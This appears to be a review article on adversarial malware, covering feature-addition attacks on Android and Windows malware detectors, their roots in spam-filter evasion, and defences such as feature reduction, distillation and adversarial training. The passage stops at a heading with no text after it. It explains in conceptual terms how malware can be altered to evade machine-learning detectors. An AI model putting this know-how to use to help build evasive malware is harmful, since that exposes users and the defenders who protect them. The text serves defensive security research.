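# Adversarial malware under discrete, functionality-preserving constraints: added features, source-code obfuscation and the detectors that resist them

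## Why programs are harder to perturb than images

Adversarial malware is malicious software altered so that a machine-learning detector labels it harmless, while still working as before. It is a subject of adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make a trained model err. Many of the field's methods come from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small for a viewer to notice. Programs rarely allow such gradual changes, because the features that detectors use are often either present or absent, and a careless edit can stop the file from running. Researchers therefore often assume that an attacker can add things to a program but not remove anything.

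Older antivirus software relies on signatures, hand-written rules that each recognise a small family of malicious programs. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) argued that these rules usually miss new malware, even when it works in the same way as older malware. Detectors that learn from examples are meant to address this weakness. They can learn from how programs behave in an isolated virtual machine, but running each program is slow, and some malware changes its behaviour under analysis. A static detector avoids both problems by examining a program's file without running it.

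### What a static detector receives

Android detectors often check each app for m properties chosen in advance, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. An extraction tool records the results in a feature vector x with m entries, where entry j is 1 if the app has property j and 0 if it does not. With a vocabulary of three properties (uses the camera, uses the microphone, uses the network), an app that uses only the camera has the vector [1,0,0].

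*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) represented apps this way, and the format has lasted. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that such a vector describes a set. The order of the entries carries no information, and the vector omits relationships inside the program, such as which function calls which. The same encoding works for the functions a Windows program imports and for the structural parts of a PDF.

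A detector can also read the raw file instead of a checklist of properties, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter. Raff and colleagues built MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program as one sequence of up to about two million bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. More recently, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, on the opening bytes of each file. Given the first 50,000 bytes, it classified 98.35% of 30,233 test files correctly.

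When source code is available, a model can take it as input instead, as a sequence of keywords, names, numbers and operators, called tokens. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) treat a short example function as 12 tokens. They encode each token as a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where that token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0.

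All of these inputs are discrete. A property is present or absent, a byte takes one of 256 values, and a token is one entry in a vocabulary. No program corresponds to a value between these.

The checklist vectors are also sparse: almost every entry is 0. In the DREBIN collection of Android apps, which Grosse and colleagues used, the vocabulary has 545,333 features and the average app has 48 of them, fewer than one in 11,000. *DeepTrust* (2025), a defence designed under the rules of a later competition, uses the same family of features, with vectors of up to 1,461,078 entries. Vocabularies grow this long because many features are names that developers make up or addresses that hardly any other app contains, and new apps keep adding more. In a recent four-year collection of apps from Google Play, Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period did not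 occur in the training year.

Designers often shorten the feature list. The 10,000-feature vocabulary that Herzog and colleagues use for comparison retains a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. Even the shorter vector is mostly zeros, each of which an attacker might turn into a 1.

### Why small steps work on pixels

Attacks on neural networks commonly start from the gradient. If f(x) is a model's output for the input x, the gradient is the list of rates at which that output changes as each entry of x changes. Write gⱼ for the rate that belongs to entry j. For a small change δ,

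f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₘδₘ.

An attacker who wants the output to rise moves each entry up where its rate is positive and down where its rate is negative.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the best-known version, the fast gradient sign method. Here f is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. By the approximation above, the loss grows by about ε times the sum of the absolute rates. Each pixel contributes very little, but an image may have a hundred thousand pixel values or more, and their contributions add up. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an iterative variant, which changes each pixel value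 by 1, recomputes the gradient and repeats, with a limit on how far any pixel may move from its original value.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so images are discrete too, but the smallest step is only 1/255 of the range, which is usually short enough for the gradient's linear approximation to hold. For a yes-or-no feature, the smallest step is the whole range. An app either requests access to the camera or does not, so a vector with 0.01 in that place doesn't correspond to any app. The attacker has to go from 0 to 1 in one jump, but the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point.

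The gradient can mislead an attacker when a feature can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a detector's malware score depends on one feature as 0.9 − 0.4x + 0.5x². At x = 0 the gradient is −0.4, which suggests that adding the feature would lower the score. The score does fall slightly at x = 0.01, from 0.9 to about 0.896, but a program can only move to x = 1, where the score rises to 1.0. Grosse and colleagues describe the same difficulty. They would like to keep each change small so that the gradient stays nearly constant, but they can only raise an entry by exactly 1. The gradient is still useful for ranking candidate edits, but it no longer reliably predicts, even approximately, what an edit will do.

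The usual limit on image attacks, a cap on the largest change to any single entry, also doesn't work for vectors of 0s and 1s, because a cap below 1 allows no edits and a cap of 1 allows any vector. Grosse and colleagues instead limit the number of edits to k, the edit budget.

Unlike similar pixel values, numerically close byte values don't necessarily have similar meanings. Feeding a model the raw values would imply that byte 100 is closer to byte 101 than to byte 200. Raff and colleagues rejected this because a byte's meaning depends on its context, as it may belong to a machine instruction, text or an image. MalConv therefore looks up a learned vector for each byte value. An attacker can compute a gradient for these vectors, but a slightly altered vector generally doesn't correspond to any byte. Source-code tokens pose the same problem, since no variable name lies a hundredth of the way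 from "sum" to "xyz".

### From "looks the same" to "behaves the same"

An altered image succeeds if a person cannot tell it from the original, and a small numerical distance is a workable proxy for that. An altered program has to do what the original did, which Srikant and colleagues call the stricter requirement. No simple distance is a proxy for it. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) note in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that changing an arbitrary byte of an executable file will most likely alter what it does or stop it from running. Yet adding a long stretch of data that the program never uses may not change its behaviour at all.

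A functionality-preserving edit is a change after which the program still does its work, and the easiest such edits are additions. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on Android detectors, explains why removals are harder. An attacker can turn a feature from 0 to 1 by adding the corresponding code or permission, but turning a 1 to a 0 may require removing or breaking something the malware needs. The app's malicious function may well depend on the features that count most heavily against it, so the most useful removals are likely to be the hardest.

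Adding material to a program is safer than removing it, but additions can still interfere with what is already there, so Grosse and colleagues allow only features that do not. Herzog and colleagues describe both removal and obfuscation (rewriting a program so that it is harder to read while its behaviour stays the same) as feasible, but leave them outside their threat model.

Fleshman and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers only add features by arguing that adding is easier and currently succeeds, so attackers have little reason to try anything more elaborate. They cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading PDF detectors made the same assumption. Their argument explains well where attackers start, but is a poorer guide to what they would do once a defence had closed that route. Fleshman and colleagues accept this, since the benefit they claim for their own defence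 is that it pushes attackers towards more difficult methods.

### The additive set

The additive rule has a compact mathematical form. For a feature vector x with m entries, the additive set S(x) contains every binary vector that keeps all the 1s of x:

S(x) = { y ∈ {0,1}ᵐ : yⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every j }.

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, write the same condition with a logical "and", as x ∧ y = x. A feature that the program already has is fixed at 1. Each absent feature can stay at 0 or become 1, independently of the others, so the size of the set is 2 to the power of the number of absent features. For [1,0,0] two features are absent, which gives four members:

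[1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1], [1,1,1].

The first is the unaltered program. For [0,1,1] the set has only two members, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1].

Sparsity makes these sets enormous. If an app has 50 features from a vocabulary of 10,000, its additive set has 2⁹⁹⁵⁰ members, a number with 2,996 digits. An edit budget of k = 20 allows at most 20 of the 9,950 missing features to be added, which still leaves about 4 × 10⁶¹ members. That is too many to try one by one, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues use gradients to pick out promising members.

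The additive set is also asymmetric, unlike the neighbourhood of small changes around an image. If one image is a small change away from another, the reverse is also true. But if y belongs to S(x) and differs from x, then x does not belong to S(y), because the added features cannot be removed.

The vector of all 1s belongs to every additive set. If a detector labels this vector benign, then in theory every malware sample can evade the detector by adding features. A detector that withstands all possible additions must therefore label the vector malware or flag nothing at all.

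### Vectors without programs

That argument holds only in theory, because no real program has every feature. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the objects (here, programs), from the feature space, which contains vectors. A feature mapping φ takes a program z to its vector φ(z).

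The hard part is converting a feature vector back into a program. Different programs can share a vector, for instance when they differ only in strings outside the vocabulary, and some vectors correspond to no program. For example, if one feature records the import of a certain function and another records the import of the library that contains it, no program has the first feature without the second. *Tarallo* (2025) states the same limitation for detectors that classify sequences of API calls, which are a program's requests to ready-made functions such as those that the operating system offers.

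For software, φ is typically not differentiable either, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient from the vector back into the code. An image's pixels are themselves the input, so an attacker who finds the right pixel values already has the altered image.

Finding a feature vector that evades a detector does not guarantee a working app that also evades it. The benchmark that *DeepTrust* uses therefore tests detectors on altered vectors in one track and on altered apps in another.

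The additive set includes feature vectors that no program produces, and it excludes programs that an attacker could create by rewriting or deleting code. Herzog and colleagues regard a feature-space attack as a theoretical upper bound on what a real attacker can do. This is right as long as the feature-space attacker can make every change the real one can. An edit budget can make the feature-space attacker the more restricted of the two, because transplanting a block of code into an app may add far more features than the budget allows. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such budgets matter less for real programs.

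*Phantomware* (2026) observes that a detector may flag every functionality-preserving variant of a malware sample, in which case no search method can succeed. As a theorem this is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it matters when an attack fails, because the search may have been poor or there may have been no evasive variant to find.

### Attacker knowledge and the spam filters

How well an attacker can search depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's outputs, which they can use to steer the search or to train an imitation of the model and attack that instead. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but defenders have a reason to assume it. Fleshman and colleagues argue that a defence that holds against full knowledge also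 covers attackers who know less.

The additive attacker comes from spam filtering and predates adversarial work on neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with complete information about the other. In its simplest scenario, "Add Words", the filter has one yes-or-no feature per word, and the spammer can only add words. The spammer loses one unit for each added word and gains 20 for a message that gets through, which in effect allows 20 additions.

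The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a separate contribution from each word. The gradient of this sum is constant, so adding a word, which changes its feature from 0 to 1, changes the score by exactly the amount the gradient gives. The spammer's best strategy is therefore to add the most legitimate-looking words first.

In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A classifier that anticipated the attack missed 93. That improvement was partly due to the set-up, in which the spammer assumed that the filter did not expect an attack.

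Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and asked what an attacker could learn from queries alone. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, the answer depends on whether the features are continuous. If they are, the attacker can estimate every weight with a manageable number of queries by gradually varying each feature until the label flips.

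An attacker cannot search gradually in this way when features are yes-or-no. Deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But an attacker can evade the model without knowing it in detail. Lowd and Meek also gave an efficient algorithm that finds an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change counts equally.

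In their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured the attack on real mail. They trained two filters with just under 290,000 features on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. An attacker who had no feedback from the filter, but compared word frequencies in public text collections, needed to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression). An attacker who could send test queries needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but used more than 60,000 queries in each case. Another method used a few thousand queries and needed 59 and 20 words.

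The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than the other filter on ordinary mail but easier to defeat with queries, because it gave some words very large weights. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective.

Fleshman and colleagues trace the additive attacker in malware research to this work. They note that defenders have a slight advantage against malware authors compared with spammers, because a malware author's modified file must still run, whereas a spammer can insert almost any text into a message.

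## Adding declared features to Android apps: the 2016 DREBIN study

Attackers can add features to Android malware much as spammers pad messages with legitimate-looking words. In 2016 Grosse and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only add features, and only ones that an app declares about itself, could mislead a neural network. In a neural network, unlike in a naive Bayes filter, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present.

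### The apps and the networks

DREBIN refers to both a malware detector and a collection of apps. *Drebin* (2014) introduced the detector, which uses static analysis, runs on the phone and shows the user the malicious patterns it finds. The detector found 94% of the malware in a large dataset with few false alarms. The collection that Grosse and colleagues used has 129,013 apps, 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious.

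The 545,333 features fall into eight groups. Four come from the manifest, a file in which each app declares its components, the permissions it requests, the hardware it needs and the types of message it responds to. The other four come from the code and record calls to restricted functions, calls to suspicious functions, the permissions the code uses, and network addresses. Component names and network addresses make up 97% of the features. Malicious apps have 62 features on average, compared with 48 for all apps.

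The later competition for which *DeepTrust* was designed allowed entrants no other features, and required them to flag fewer than 1% of benign apps.

Grosse and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 10 to 300 neurons each. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on 0. The last layer produces two numbers, z_b for benign and z_m for malware, and converts them to probabilities that add up to 1:

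F_b = exp(z_b) / (exp(z_b) + exp(z_m)), F_m = 1 − F_b.

The network labels an app malware if F_m is the larger of the two.

Malware makes up only 4.3% of the collection, so Grosse and colleagues raised its share in the training batches to between 10% and 50%. Networks trained with a larger share generally missed less malware but flagged more benign apps. A network with two layers of 200 neurons, trained on 30% malware, missed 9.7% of malware and flagged 1.3% of benign apps. Trained on 50% malware, it missed 6.4% and flagged 4.0%. The overall accuracies were 98.4% and 95.9%, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that labelled every app benign would score 95.7%.

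### The greedy gradient method

The attacker knows the network completely and starts from the feature vector of a malicious app that the network detects. The aim is to find a vector in the app's additive set that the network labels benign, using at most k = 20 additions from a permitted list. Grosse and colleagues adapted a method for images to this task. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the benign probability F_b at the current vector.
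2. Among the permitted features that are still absent, find the one with the largest positive gradient.
3. Change that feature from 0 to 1.

The search stops when the network labels the vector benign, when the number of additions reaches 20, or when no permitted absent feature has a positive gradient. Such a search is called greedy because it takes the step that looks best at the moment and never reconsiders it.

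A single gradient computation gives the rate at which the network's output changes with each feature, and the attack needs at most 20 such computations per app. Testing each permitted addition separately would take more than 200,000 evaluations of the network at every step.

The permitted list contains only manifest features, which are about 43% of the vocabulary. Grosse and colleagues chose them because an extra declaration does not interfere with what the app already does, whereas changes to the code need more care. They allowed at most 20 additions so that an altered app would not have an unusual number of features. With all 20, an average malicious app would go from 62 features to 82, and a quarter of malicious apps already have 83 or more. They altered feature vectors in their experiments and report no tests of rebuilt apps.

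### A linear detector and its ceiling

For a linear detector, the greedy method finds the best possible attack. Suppose that the malware score of an app is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b,

and that the detector labels the app malware when s(x) is 0 or more. A feature with a positive weight counts towards malware, and one with a negative weight counts towards benign. The following toy detector has five features, invented weights and b = 0.

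| Feature | Weight | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **2.0** | **2.4** |

App A starts with a score of 2.0. Adding feature 2 lowers it to 0.8, adding feature 3 lowers it to 0.1, and adding feature 5 lowers it to −0.2, so the detector labels the app benign. An attacker therefore needs a budget of at least three features to evade the detector. App B has the same three useful additions, but they lower its score only from 2.4 to 0.2, so no budget is large enough to evade the detector.

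As in the naive Bayes spam filter, each addition changes the score by a fixed amount, here the feature's weight. The best k additions are therefore the k absent features with the most negative weights, and the lowest score that the attacker can reach is

s(x) + (the sum of the k most negative weights among permitted absent features),

leaving out any weight that is not negative. If this is still 0 or more, every additive attack within the budget fails. The defender can compute this limit for each app by sorting a list of weights.

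The gradient method picks the same features in the same order. If the detector turns its score into a benign probability F_b = 1/(1 + exp(s)), the gradient for feature j is −wⱼF_b(1 − F_b). The factor F_b(1 − F_b) is the same for every feature, so the feature with the most negative weight has the largest positive gradient.

The original DREBIN detector is linear, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked it by sorting its weights in this way. They also showed that the average fall in score per changed feature cannot exceed the largest absolute weight, so an attacker must change more features when the detector's weights are spread evenly over many of them.

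They tested this by training a version of the detector with a cap on every weight. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the capped version's rate fell that far only after fifteen. Both detectors used a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps. The capped version detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

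Spreading the weights across features cannot protect a detector if the features are too easy to change. In the same experiments, an attacker who imitated typical benign apps made malware vectors almost indistinguishable from benign ones after enough changes. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the choice of features is then the weakness, because no learning method could separate the two groups.

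### When features interact

In a neural network, one addition can change the value of another. Consider three absent features a, b and c and the malware score

s = 2.0 − 1.0a − 0.6b − 0.6c − 1.2bc.

When b and c occur together, the last term adds evidence that the app is benign. A network can produce this term with one hidden neuron that computes max(0, b + c − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present.

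With a budget of two, the greedy method first adds a, which has the steepest gradient. It then adds b or c, and the score ends at 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the detector still labels the app malware. Adding b and c instead would have lowered the score to 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.4, but the greedy method misses this pair because both have shallower gradients than a at the start.

Interactions can also stop the search too early. If the malware score is 2.0 + 0.1b + 0.1c − 3.0bc, both gradients are positive at the start, so the greedy method stops without adding either feature. Adding both would lower the score to −0.8.

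There is a theory of when greedy choices are safe. Write G(A) for the fall in malware score that a set of additions A achieves. G is submodular if a further addition e never gains more when other additions have already been made:

G(A ∪ {e}) − G(A) ≥ G(B ∪ {e}) − G(B) whenever A is contained in B and e is not in B.

If this condition of diminishing returns holds and no addition reduces the fall, picking the addition with the largest actual gain at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible fall. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved the condition for some neural text classifiers under a simplifying assumption. Both toy scores above violate it because adding b increases the gain from c. The guarantee also wouldn't apply directly to the Android attack, which ranks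 additions by gradient instead of measuring their actual gains.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that when some additions hurt the attack, a search that can also undo its choices does better in theory and in practice. The additive rule allows this because it protects only the malware's original features, so an attacker can remove a feature added earlier. Grosse and colleagues did not include such a step, so their evasion rates are a lower bound on what their attacker could achieve.

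Later work suggests that the bound can be loose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked an undefended network with 10,000 DREBIN-style features. They relaxed the features to fractions between 0 and 1, then rounded the result back to 0s and 1s. One standard image attack produced many small fractional changes and evaded the network 49% of the time with the better of the two usual rounding methods. When they instead applied the changes one feature at a time, largest first, and stopped as soon as the network labelled the vector benign, the same attack succeeded every time.

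Their own attack evaded the undefended network on more than 90% of malware samples with fewer than 10 changes, and on all of them with up to 20. The comparison with 2016 is inexact because they also allowed removals. But the rounding result alone is reason to be careful when interpreting a low evasion rate, since a weak search can produce one even when the detector isn't strong.

### How often the attack succeeded

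Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks. Their evasion rate is the share of the malware detected by a network before the edits that it labels benign afterwards. This rate ranged from 35% to 84%, and the mean number of additions from 10.5 to 17.8. The table shows some of their results.

| Neurons per layer | Malware in training batches | Benign apps flagged | Unaltered malware missed | Evasion rate | Mean additions |
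|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200 | 10% | 0.32% | 17.18% | 78.28% | 10.99 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 1.29% | 9.73% | 63.08% | 14.52 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 3.19% | 8.13% | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 200, 200 | 50% | 3.96% | 6.37% | 69.35% | 13.47 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 5.11% | 7.34% | 84.05% | 11.48 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 5.82% | 10.81% | 35.31% | 17.79 |

For the two-layer, 200-neuron network trained with 30% malware, the attack lowers the detection rate from about 90% to 33%.

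The paper's text gives 50% as the minimum evasion rate, for the network with layers of 200 and 10 neurons. That matches the result for this network with 30% malware in training, but the table lists lower rates of 35.3% and 36.6% with 40% and 50% malware. The text also states that a larger share of malware in training generally lowers the evasion rate, but for the 200-neuron networks above, the rate falls and then rises again.

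The most resistant network was hard to evade partly because it raised many false alarms, flagging about one benign app in 17. Only two of the 35 networks would have met the later competition's 1% limit on false alarms. Attacks on those two succeeded 75% and 78% of the time, among the higher rates, and needed the fewest added features on average. But false alarms don't fully explain resistance, since the network with two layers of 10 neurons flagged 5.1% of benign apps and still had the highest evasion rate.

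Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, repeated the experiment with the two-layer, 200-neuron network and 30% malware, matching the original set-up as closely as possible. The new network did better on unmodified apps, missing 6.3% of malware and flagging 0.2% of benign apps, but the attack evaded it 96.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% in the original study. Kouzemtchenko doesn't explain the gap, so it is safer to treat the 63.1% figure as the result for one trained network than as a property of the architecture.

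That figure nevertheless became the headline result when Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) published the study at the ESORICS security conference as *Adversarial examples for malware detection*. The abstract gives it as a share of all malware samples, although the rate excludes malware the network had already missed. The published version concentrates on the 200-neuron network, with evasion rates from 63% to 69%, so the disputed minimum no longer appears. It also adds that the attack used only 89 different features across all the altered samples. The linear example suggests that this is because most features that count strongly towards benign are absent from most malware, so the same few additions are useful for many samples.

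### Adding compared with removing

How much the additive rule costs the attacker depends on whether removals would have worked better.

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared adding features with removing them in attacks on a network with four hidden layers. They used DREBIN, reduced to the 500 features most strongly associated with the labels, and a collection of 398 apps with 330 permission features. One attack made up to 25 changes, adding the features with the largest gradients, and was equivalent to the method of Grosse and colleagues. A second removed the features that contributed most to a malware classification, and a third alternated between adding and removing. Each attack also had a version that chose features at random instead of by the size of the gradient. The rates below cover all malware in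 the test set, including the samples that the network missed before any edits (5.6% on DREBIN and 11.7% on the permission data).

| Edits | DREBIN, by gradient | DREBIN, at random | Permission data, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 32.8% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Removing | 25.4% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Alternating | 27.0% | 18.1% | 100% |

On this version of DREBIN, the attacker who added features did better than the one who removed them, so there is no sign that the add-only rule weakened the attack. Knowing the gradient was essential for adding features but made almost no difference to removing them, probably because the features are sparse. An app has few features to remove, so removing them at random soon hits an important one, but it has hundreds of absent features, and adding most of them would barely affect the score.

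The alternating attacker could end up with a lower rate, despite having more kinds of edit available, because its schedule forced a removal after every addition, even when another addition would have been better. With the same budget and a perfect search, an attacker who could choose the best edit of either kind would always do at least as well as one who could only add. Podschwadt and Takabi did not test that attacker, so their comparison doesn't measure the full effect of the add-only rule.

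An earlier study, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite order. It used nearly 2.4 million Windows files and 50,000 features, which recorded what each program did in an emulator. After 20 changes, removing features that pointed to malware was generally more effective than adding features that pointed to benign software. A rule allowing only additions would have made this attacker less effective, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the reason for their opposite results is hard to isolate.

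Both studies treat removing a feature as if it were as easy as adding one. Stokes and colleagues assume that malware authors can find another way to achieve the same effect, but acknowledge that they could not rewrite the programs to check this. Demontis and colleagues point out that hiding a call to a system function on Android may require new calls that also look suspicious, and that a mistake can make Android close the app. Removing a feature is therefore likely to take more work than adding one, even where the removal achieves more.

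The attack that Demontis and colleagues simulated mostly added features against the ordinary detector, but mostly removed them against the detector with capped weights. Tuning had left the capped detector with larger weights for features typical of malware than for those typical of benign apps, so adding features helped the attacker less.

### Training on fewer features

Grosse and colleagues tried several defences on networks with two layers of 200 neurons. They first trained on fewer features, hoping to leave the attacker fewer options, but most versions of this defence made evasion easier.

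The worst result came from training on manifest features alone, which raised the evasion rate from about 62% to as much as 99%. These are exactly the features the attacker can add. In the original network, the attacker also had to outweigh evidence of malware from the code, which they could not change, but a network trained only on the manifest lacks that evidence.

They also tried dropping the largest feature groups, or features that occur in very few apps. This usually weakened the network as well. One version lowered the evasion rate by about 8 percentage points, but not consistently across networks. They then ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about the label. With the 1,600 most informative features or fewer, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed about 12.5 added features on average, compared with about 15 for the full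 network. Using the least informative features was worse still, with an average evasion rate of 82%.

Grosse and colleagues' explanation is that each feature has more influence when there are fewer features. This agrees with the result Demontis and colleagues derived for linear detectors, that evenly spread weights force the attacker to make more changes.

Podschwadt and Takabi suggest the reverse for their own data. They say that selecting 500 features may have left the attack with fewer useful features to add, which would explain why it evaded the DREBIN network only a third of the time. Dropping features can limit the attacker in this way, but it can also remove evidence that keeps the malware score high. Which effect is larger depends on the features that remain. Podschwadt and Takabi did not attack the same network with the full vocabulary, so their result does not show whether selecting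 features made the attack harder.

### Distillation and hidden gradients

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. As a defence, it uses two networks of the same size. The first network supplies a probability for each training app, and the second learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the original yes-or-no labels. During training, the networks divide z_b and z_m by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme.

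Distillation was meant to make the second network respond less to small changes. Stokes and colleagues show that the gradient of the output contains a factor of 1/T, and infer that a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive. In the experiments of Grosse and colleagues, distillation lowered the evasion rate to 38.5% in the best case they describe, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Earlier work on images had reported an evasion rate of about 5% with distillation.

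A small gradient does not have to mean a robust network, however. For two classes, the gradient of the benign probability is

∂F_b/∂xⱼ = F_b(1 − F_b) × ∂(z_b − z_m)/∂xⱼ.

The first factor depends only on how confident the network's current prediction is, so it is the same for every feature. The second measures how feature j shifts the balance of evidence.

Suppose a network gives an app a 99.3% probability of being malware. Without a temperature, this means z_m exceeds z_b by 5. A network trained at T = 100 needs a gap of 500 to give the same probability, because it divides the gap by 100. In use, the temperature returns to 1 and the gap is no longer divided, so F_b is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. Every entry of the computed gradient is then 0 as well, and the greedy method stops because no addition appears to help. But added features still shift z_b and z_m as before,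 and a large enough shift still changes the label.

In Kouzemtchenko's tests, the greedy attack succeeded against the distilled networks only 3.4% to 6.8% of the time, down from 96.7% against the unprotected network. But when Kouzemtchenko took the altered samples made using the unprotected network and gave them to a network distilled at T = 100, it misclassified 95.3% of them. Distillation had hidden the gradient that the attack relied on, a problem known as gradient masking, but had done almost nothing to stop malware altered using the unprotected network.

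Defenders can test their network by comparing a direct attack, made with full knowledge of the network, with one developed on a different network and then transferred. The direct attack should do at least as well. If the transferred attack does far better, the direct attack has failed for some reason other than the network's robustness.

Grosse and colleagues did not run this test, so part of the improvement they measured may have the same cause. Podschwadt and Takabi found that distillation did not protect against the greedy additive attack on the permission data, where the evasion rate stayed at 100%.

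The same doubt applies to the favourable results that Stokes and colleagues reported for distillation, which they also tested with direct attacks. In their experiments, a majority vote among three or five networks resisted attacks better than distillation did. Podschwadt and Takabi tested an ensemble of three differently shaped networks on the permission data, but the greedy attack still succeeded every time.

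### Retraining on altered malware

For the remaining defence, Grosse and colleagues generated 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples, labelled them as malware and used them to train each network for one more round. For the network trained with 30% malware, 100 samples lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 samples raised it to 79%. For the network trained with 50% malware, the rate fell at best from 69% to 68%.

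These changes are small compared with the unexplained variation in the study. The network that starts at 73% here is listed at 63% in the main results table, a difference of 10 percentage points, while the largest improvement is 6 points. The experiment also used only one round of retraining, after which the attacker could search for new weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues recommend repeating the process, or generating altered samples throughout training.

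Podschwadt and Takabi did the latter on the permission data, using a method that Al-Dujaili and colleagues had developed for Windows programs. The evasion rate fell from 100% to 27.5% for attacks that added features but stayed at 100% for attacks that removed them. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

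## Windows programs as lists of imported functions: attack and adversarial training

Podschwadt and Takabi borrowed their training method from a 2018 study of Windows programs by Al-Dujaili and colleagues. The method, called SLEIPNIR, generates new altered malware at every training step to target the network's current weaknesses.

Windows programs rely on functions that the operating system supplies, such as those for opening files, and each program file lists the functions it imports. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found 22,761 different functions in their collection and used each as a yes-or-no feature. Their attacker can only add imports, so the possible altered versions of a program x form its additive set S(x).

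The dataset contained 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files, with 60% used for training and 20% for testing. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. A file counted as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if more than half did. This rule excludes doubtful files, so the task was probably easier than detecting malware in practice. The detector was a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons.

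### Training against the worst addition

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. The loss for one program is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each malicious program with the altered version that has the highest loss. For a batch of s programs, the objective is

minimise over θ: (1/s) × [ Σ max L(θ, x′, malware) + Σ L(θ, x, benign) ].

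The first sum runs over the malicious programs in the batch, and each maximum is over all x′ in S(x). In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the additions that most mislead the current network. The defender adjusts the weights in the outer problem to reduce the resulting loss. The second sum is the ordinary loss on benign programs, which stay unaltered because their developers have no reason to make them look malicious.

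Take the malware vector [1,0,0], whose additive set has four members, and suppose that the network gives them these probabilities of being malware:

| Vector | Malware probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| [1,1,0] | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| [1,1,1] | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.11 and barely changes the network. Adversarial training uses the loss of 1.61, so it changes the weights to raise the malware probability that the network assigns to [1,1,1].

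For smooth loss functions, Danskin's theorem justifies training on the exact worst version in an additive set, because the gradient there gives a direction in which the defender can lower the maximum loss. But these sets are too large to search completely, so in practice the defender trains on the worst version that some search method finds. A weak search underestimates the maximum, and the network then learns to resist only the versions that the search can reach.

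### Four ways to search

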